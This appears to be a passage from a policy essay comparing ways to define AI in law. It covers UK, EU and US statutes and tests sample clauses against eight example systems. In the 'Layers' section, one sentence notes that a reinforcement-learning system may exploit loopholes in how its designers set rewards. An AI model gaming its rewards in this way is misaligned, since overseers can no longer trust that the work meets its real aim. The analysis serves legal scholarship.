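The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 avoids the boundary between models and systems because it regulates online services. It covers services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explained on 3 February that a chatbot is entirely outside the act if it meets three conditions:

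- people can interact only with the chatbot, not with other users;
- it doesn't search multiple websites or databases when it answers;
- it can't generate pornography.

Even when the act covers a chatbot, it does not regulate everything the chatbot generates. This limited what Ofcom, the regulator, could do about the Grok images. Ofcom had opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January because users were sharing the images there. But it could not investigate xAI's standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. It could only consider whether xAI had complied with the rules on age checks for pornography.

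The same illegal picture of a mayor could therefore lead to different duties, depending on the functions around the model:

| How the chatbot provides the picture | Do the act's duties on illegal content apply? |
|---|---|
| It posts the picture on a social network | Yes |
| It lets its users share the picture with each other | Yes |
| It searches the web while making the picture | Possibly, if the picture counts as search content |
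| It makes the picture privately without searching | No |

If the picture in the last row were pornographic, the provider would need age checks, but these would not help an adult mayor. The rule on pornography also depends on the medium. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* describes the rule as covering images, video and audio, so a chatbot that writes explicit stories apparently needs no age checks.

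These gaps concerned companies' duties. Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent was already an offence, and creating or requesting one became an offence on 6 February.

The UK government promised to make every chatbot provider comply with the duties on illegal content. The House of Lords went further on 18 March and voted to amend the Crime and Policing Bill to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. In *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), the law firm RPC expected the government to oppose this because the government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page.

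Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services in serious offences. The section itself imposes no duties on chatbots. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, "no matter what proportion of content on the service is AI-generated". This definition covers both poster products, whichever model makes the picture. The section defines AI only as "short for artificial intelligence", though the regulations may specify what counts as AI-generated.

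The minister can also set different rules for different tools within the same service. The rules for a chatbot's image tool could therefore be stricter than those for its text replies, even if one model produces both the images and the text.

The gap remained after the new act passed. In October, *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), still described the Online Safety Act as applying to user-to-user and search services. The government must report on its progress by 31 December 2026 unless it presents draft regulations first. Changing the law through regulations is quick but gives Parliament little control, since it can only accept or reject them. The law lecturer Elena Abrusci called the remaining supervision "extremely limited" in Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*.

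### Duties on outputs and duties on models

The way a product combines its models makes little difference to some duties and a great deal to others.

| Duty | What it applies to | First product | Second product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking synthetic content in the EU | The output of a system | The app's maker marks the poster | The same |
| Preventing nudification in the EU | A system | The app's maker needs safeguards | The same |
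| Publishing a summary of training data in the EU | A general-purpose model | One summary for each model | One summary for text and pictures |
| Reporting on frontier models in California | A model above the compute threshold | Usually covers only the LLM | Covers the model that draws |
| Ideological neutrality in US federal purchasing | An LLM | Covers the description, but probably not the image model | Covers text and pictures |

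The first two duties apply to the company that offers the finished product, so they can apply however many models were used to make the poster. The other duties require someone to identify a particular model. A law could not replace all of those with duties on outputs, because some problems begin in training and are hard to detect from a poster.

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, partly because it found that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using personal data in training. OpenAI restored the service after giving users more information and rights, but did not disclose whether it had removed the data from the model. Under the definitions Sun and colleagues propose, a complaint about training data concerns the model, while a complaint about data that a product looks up during use concerns the system. For example, the maker of a poster app can delete a mayor's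 portrait from the database the app uses. If the image model learned the mayor's face in training, the app's maker can block requests for the mayor, but only somebody who can retrain the model has a chance of removing the face from its parameters.

For duties that must apply to a specific model, separate definitions of language and image models work in the first product, where each model has its own developer and training data. In the second product, the same model would meet both definitions, and its developer could comply with both sets of duties if they were compatible. But a law that defined an image model as one that produces only images would not cover the second product, and a company could avoid that law by merging its image model with an LLM. A duty to disclose the pictures used in training would avoid this problem if it applied to any model trained to generate images, whatever else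 the model could do.

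## One definition, separate definitions or layers

Legislators can start with a duty or with a class of technology. If they start with a duty, such as disclosing the images used in training, they then decide who should bear it. If they start with classes, they can apply every duty to anything that counts as AI, or define language, image and video models separately and assign duties to each. A layered statute combines the two approaches by defining a broad base term and adding a separate test to each duty, such as the kind of output or the amount of training compute.

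These designs are easier to compare if each has to achieve the same things. Suppose a legislature wants:

- marks on realistic synthetic images, audio and video;
- safeguards against sexual images of real people;
- tests of powerful models for help with weapons and hacking;
- checks for bias in software that helps employers choose staff.

### One broad definition

A statute with a single definition might read:

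> An "AI system" is a machine-based system that works out from its input what output to produce. Every provider must mark the output of its AI system, prevent the system from producing sexual images of real people, test whether it can help with weapons or hacking, and check it for bias.

The main advantage of a broad definition is that a company can't escape the law by choosing a different technique. Joanna Bryson, a Berlin-based professor of ethics and technology, made this case in 2022, when some people wanted to limit the EU's AI Act to "complex" machine learning. She warned that such a limit could leave AI without oversight, and argued that a simple, broad definition would encourage clear and maintainable systems, according to Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*. The reasoning is presumably that a company covered either way will prefer a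 system it can explain to a regulator.

Bryson's own definitions are very broad. In a set of slides, Bryson (2021) defines intelligence as "doing the right thing at the right time" and AI as intelligence that somebody built deliberately. *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bryson, 2019) describes AI as artefacts that detect contexts for human action, or machines that act on such contexts themselves. A thermostat does this when it detects that a room is cold and turns on the heating.

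But Bryson does not want every duty to apply to thermostats. Bryson (2024), in *Human Experience and AI Regulation*, notes approvingly that the AI Act has only one requirement for all AI, that it be identifiable as AI, and that the Act adds record-keeping for high-risk uses. Bryson (2025), in *From Definition to Regulation*, calls the Act "rock-solid". This supports a layered statute, with a broad base term and heavier duties on narrower groups. Even the duty to identify AI is narrower than Bryson suggests, since the Act imposes it on systems that deal directly with people and not, for example, on software that routes parcels.

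*More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz, 2021) warned that the draft AI Act would regulate a wide range of ordinary software at great cost. *The AI Act Should Be Technology Neutral* (Grady, 2023) argued that the definition should cover only specific AI approaches that create significant challenges. This objection to breadth is stronger against the sample clause than against the Act, which places few duties on ordinary software. Under the sample clause, the maker of an image upscaler would have to test whether the tool helps people build biological weapons.

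Despite its title, the Technology Policy Institute's *We Need a New Definition of AI* recommends going back to an old one. It questions whether the definition in the U.S. Code includes generative AI, and adds that a reading broad enough to include it would also cover search engines and shops' "frequently bought together" suggestions. The institute prefers the definition in the defence authorisation act for 2019, which has five alternative descriptions of AI, including systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, systems designed to think or act like a human, and techniques designed to approximate a cognitive task.

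The older text does include generative AI more clearly, but the institute's claim that it better excludes ordinary software is doubtful. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook from the think tank Aspen Digital, compares the most influential legal definitions of AI. In its entry on the defence act, Mark Dalton finds that the words about cognitive tasks could cover basic statistical models and rule-based systems. They arguably cover the hiring formula too, because it approximates a personnel officer's judgement.

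Dalton attributes the definition's breadth to its original purpose, which was to help the Defense Department coordinate and fund its AI projects. A vague definition does little harm for that purpose, but it does much more when it determines whom a regulator can fine. The Technology Policy Institute recognises part of this problem, noting that a bill on AI labels used the older definition, which might require labels on simple image filters and teach people to ignore the labels.

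### Separate classes for language, image and video models

A statute with separate classes might read:

> A "language model" is a model trained to generate text, an "image model" one trained to generate still pictures, and a "video model" one trained to generate moving pictures. Providers of language models must test whether the models can help with weapons and hacking. Providers of image and video models must mark their output and prevent sexual images of real people. If a model meets several definitions, its provider has the duties attached to each.

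Schuett supplies a premise for this design by pointing out that systems which play games, write coherent text or create fake videos have very different risk profiles and need different treatment. Classes based on the medium are easy to apply, because anyone can see whether a product produces text or images. They also let legislators write duties that make sense for only one medium, such as the US order's requirement that a language model acknowledge uncertainty.

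The last sentence of the clause deals with multimodal models. It makes "image model" mean any model that generates images, so the class works like an output test in a layered statute. Without that sentence, a company could argue that a chat model that also generates images belongs only to the language class.

Separate definitions are distinctive because they make every duty depend on the medium, including duties for harms that depend on something else. A small model that only summarises emails needs weapons tests because it writes text. Rules on biased hiring have no natural place in the statute, since an employer can discriminate with any kind of software. A voice-cloning model belongs to none of the three classes, and adding an audio class would still leave the next new medium uncovered.

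### Layers

Schuett accepts that different systems need different rules but does not sort them by medium. On this view, legislators should start from the risks that they want to reduce and define the scope by what causes them:

- **How a system is made.** In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards and may exploit loopholes in how its designers set them. A law aimed at this risk can name the method.
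- **What people use it for.** A law on self-driving cars can use the six levels of automation in an existing industry standard, which US and EU policymakers have already adopted.
- **What it can do.** A law can cover systems that physically manipulate their surroundings, or that make decisions without human involvement.

Schuett rates all three kinds of definition as precise, understandable and practicable. None avoids under-inclusion, and only definitions by use avoid over-inclusion. Schuett therefore recommends combining them, for example in a law on "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (learning from labelled examples).

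Combining conditions makes a law less over-inclusive, but each condition also gives suppliers a way to avoid the law. If a supplier trained a police system on unlabelled photographs, Schuett's clause would not apply, although a false match could lead to the same wrongful arrest. The clause would be better without the condition about training. The high score Schuett gave technical definitions for precision also looks dated, because developers now mix techniques and sometimes refuse to disclose them.

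A layered statute could use Schuett's approach while keeping a broad base term:

> "AI system" has the broad meaning given above. (a) The provider of an AI system that generates realistic images, audio or video must mark them. (b) Nobody may offer an AI system that foreseeably makes sexual images of real people without their consent and lacks adequate safeguards. (c) The developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must test whether it can help with weapons or hacking. (d) Anyone who uses software to help choose job applicants must check it for bias.

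Paragraph (d) refers to "software" because a duty can apply only to what its base term covers. If the paragraph said "AI system", it would probably not cover the hiring formula, whatever else it required. The US Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill from 2019, similarly regulates "automated decision systems" without requiring that they be AI. The OECD had to revise its definition when generative AI arrived, but the bill's definition needed no update, according to Cavello and colleagues.

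Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, argue that the AI Act's definition of AI mainly establishes the regulator's authority and is not enough on its own. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which the state later postponed, shows how further layers can help. Its base definition closely follows the OECD's, but its main duties concern systems that make "consequential" decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. It excludes calculators, spell-checkers and video games unless they make such decisions.

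A badly drafted layer can still cover far too much. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines a Texas bill that defined a decision as anything with a material effect on access to a service or opportunity. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Paragraph (d) would need to be explicitly limited to software that assesses applicants.

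### Leaving the technology out

Paul Waller, a visiting fellow at the University of Bradford, would remove even the base term, "artificial intelligence". He argues that it began as the name of a research field, like "physics", and that legislators mistakenly treat it as a thing. He says lawmakers had no reason to worry about E=mc² until people could release the energy from nuclear fission, and he thinks regulators should likewise look at the point where one person's actions may harm another. The rules would then belong to fields such as medicine, employment and policing, many of which already have regulators.

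Nicholas Garcia makes a milder version of this argument in the handbook by Cavello and colleagues. US telecommunications law assumed that each call had its own circuit, so it was hard to apply to networks that send data in packets. Garcia concludes that legislators should sometimes avoid defining AI, because most of the harms they worry about existed before AI.

This approach suits the duty on biased hiring and much of the rule on sexual images, since a fake nude does the same damage when made by hand. It is much less suited to testing whether models can help people with weapons. Those tests should happen before anyone misuses the model, so the law has to identify which models need them. Waller thinks regulators generally need not worry about experiments until they leave the laboratory, but somebody could steal a dangerous model before its release.

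### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want laws on the most advanced AI to cover large developers instead of particular models. Their sample definition applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

They doubt that training compute will remain a good guide to danger. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better when it spends longer on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. It is also increasingly unclear which operations to count, for example when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point.

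Some dangers also come from the company rather than from any one model. A spy could steal an important algorithm, or an employee could sabotage the safety checks. A law that requires a report on each new model must also define "new", which is hard because developers constantly adjust and combine existing models. A law that regulates companies can instead require regular reports on everything they are training and using.

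A company test only partly solves the problem of definition. The sample text covers research on "natural language or other modalities", so it can include images and video. But the research must be aimed at models that perform a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason about as well as people or better. If a company spent $1.2 billion a year on video generators alone, its lawyers and the regulator would again have to argue about whether making videos is one task or many.

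Ball and Ramakrishnan intend their proposal only for risks from the most advanced AI. They concede that it could miss a great deal if dangerous abilities spread to smaller developers, and that they don't have a very good answer to this problem. It would also be useless against a nudification app, whose maker may spend very little. A spending test therefore works best as one layer, perhaps as an alternative to the compute threshold in paragraph (c). Lawfare describes another proposal, which would bind all frontier developers to the rules of a self-regulatory body. That proposal would still require a definition of "frontier developer".

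### Scoring the designs

The table scores the three sample statutes on the six requirements. The scores are judgements, as Schuett's were.

| Requirement | One broad definition | Separate classes | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No: an upscaler needs weapons tests | No: so does a small model that summarises emails | Mostly: each duty has its own limits |
| Not under-inclusive | Mostly, but probably misses the hiring formula | No: misses the formula and voice cloning | Partly: misses any harm without a layer |
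| Precise | No: it is unclear what "works out" excludes | Mostly: the medium is usually obvious | Partly: a compute threshold is precise, "adequate" is not |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Debatable: a reader must check several tests |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Partly: outsiders can see the output but not the training compute |
| Flexible | Yes | No: a new medium needs a new class | Yes: legislators can change one layer and keep the rest |

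Separate classes are the easiest to use, but they give the wrong result in too many cases for that to justify choosing them. A small company might find the layered statute hard to follow, but it could skip most of the paragraphs once it knew what its product generated and who used it.

### The eight test systems

The next table collects the results for the main tests. The column on frontier models assumes the same sizes as before.

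| System | AI system (EU) | "Transformer-based" clause | LLM (US order) | General-purpose model (EU) | Frontier model (California, New York) | Hidden mark (EU) | Nudification ban (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Text-only LLM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. Multimodal chat model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Without adequate safeguards |
| 3. Image-only generator | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless unusually narrow | No | Yes | Without adequate safeguards |
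| 4. Text-to-video generator | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes | No | Yes | Without adequate safeguards |
| 5. Image upscaler | Yes | Probably not | No | No | No | Usually not | Usually not |
| 6. Diffusion language model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 7. Nudification app | Yes | Depends on the open model | No | Probably, but only the model inside it | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Spreadsheet formula | Probably not | No | No | No | No | No | No |

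**One broad definition** would place all four duties on the first seven systems and probably none on the formula, the only product on the list built to choose between job applicants. The upscaler would need marks, filters, weapons tests and bias checks. The image generator's maker would have to test it for help with hacking, which would cost money without making anyone safer.

**Separate classes** would treat the multimodal chat model correctly because of the sentence about overlapping definitions. They would still require weapons tests for the small diffusion language model, and marks on holiday photographs that somebody had only sharpened. The most serious error is that the clause might miss the firm behind the nudification app, because it regulates providers of models.

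**Layers** would ban the nudification app, require tests of the two leading chat models and cover the hiring formula. The upscaler would escape most duties if paragraph (a) had an exception like the EU's for standard editing. But the statute would not cover some harms. An LLM could write an unmarked false news article or a sexual story about a real teacher, and a small model trained on a larger one's answers could help with hacking without reaching 10²⁵ operations. Legislators could address each of these gaps by adding or changing a paragraph.

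The tests in the table all depend on a system's technology or its output, so none of them covers the formula. Only a rule about how employers use software applies to it. This supports O'Shaughnessy's preference for broad definitions where simple systems can do serious harm.

### Keeping definitions current

Compute thresholds and lists of uses become outdated faster than legislatures can amend them. In the EU, legislators can let the European Commission change parts of a law through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the compute threshold for systemic risk in this way as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can also add to the list of high-risk uses, as Egleston and Twiggs (2024) explain in *Lack of AI definition gives lawmakers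 difficult task*.

A delegated act is binding, so companies know which rules apply to them once it takes effect, but it can disrupt their plans. Suppose a developer plans to use 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model, to stay below the 10²⁵ threshold. If the Commission lowers the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ during training, the developer must comply with safety duties it had not expected. Advance notice and a transition period would reduce this problem.

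Agency guidelines are quicker to change but offer less certainty, because a court may disagree with them. Stan Adams, writing in the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, considers this a reasonable trade-off for the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Adams still expects the guidelines to lag slightly behind the newest models, partly because leading companies do much of their research in secret.

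American agencies have less freedom. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses this change and the major questions doctrine, under which agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The Court accepted that Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term, so the introduction to the Aspen handbook goes too far in concluding that legislators can no longer leave definitions to agencies. A US statute should therefore specify which number or list the agency may change, and within what limits.

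Review dates give companies the most certainty but make the law the least flexible. California's SB 53 requires a state department to review its definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature. The definitions don't change until the legislature acts, so an outdated threshold could remain in force for years.

Lists of examples help the makers of the products they name. Colorado's exclusions spare the makers of calculators and spell-checkers an expensive argument about whether their products "infer". The maker of a similar but unlisted product gets less help, and may be worse off than with no list if a court concludes that legislators left the product out deliberately.

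Legislators can also use a standard that changes without amendment. Bryson argues that the AI Act does this by bringing digital products under product law, which requires companies to follow best practice in their sector. When one company publishes a better safety method, its competitors have to catch up. This is probably the best way to keep "adequate" in paragraph (b) current, but a company may not learn that its filter had fallen behind best practice until it is in court.

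The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and update the definition over time. This definition would track the actual risk more closely than a compute threshold. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such definitions give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, and that researchers still disagree about how to measure these capabilities. The proposal would work better if the federal body tested the models itself.

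### Redesigning products to avoid the law

Companies will sometimes change a product to escape a definition, and this can be what the legislature wanted. If the maker of a photo editor avoids the nudification ban by adding a filter that works, fewer people get hurt. But if a company avoids a rule on transformers by using another kind of network, the product is as dangerous as before. Changing a product to escape a definition is more likely to prevent harm the more closely the definition is tied to that harm.

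| Test | Possible redesign | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Image model | An LLM writes code that draws the picture on the user's computer | Apply the duty to what the user sees |
| Training compute | The developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, or gives it more time to think | Test the finished model with ample compute |
| Known dangerous ability | The developer avoids testing for it | Let an outside body test |
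| Release of a new model | The developer updates an old model in many small steps | Require reports at fixed intervals |
| Decision without human involvement | An employee approves every score without reading it | Cover software that assists human judgement |
| Company spending | The owner divides research between subsidiaries | Add up spending under common control |

Canada's directive on automated decisions already deals with human involvement, because it covers technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision makers". For companies that divide their spending among related firms, Ball and Ramakrishnan point to banking and labour law, which have long had ways of treating such firms as one. They expect such tricks to be obvious among the few companies at the frontier. Regulators will find them harder to spot among thousands of small app makers, who can change a product's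 name, owner and host country within days.
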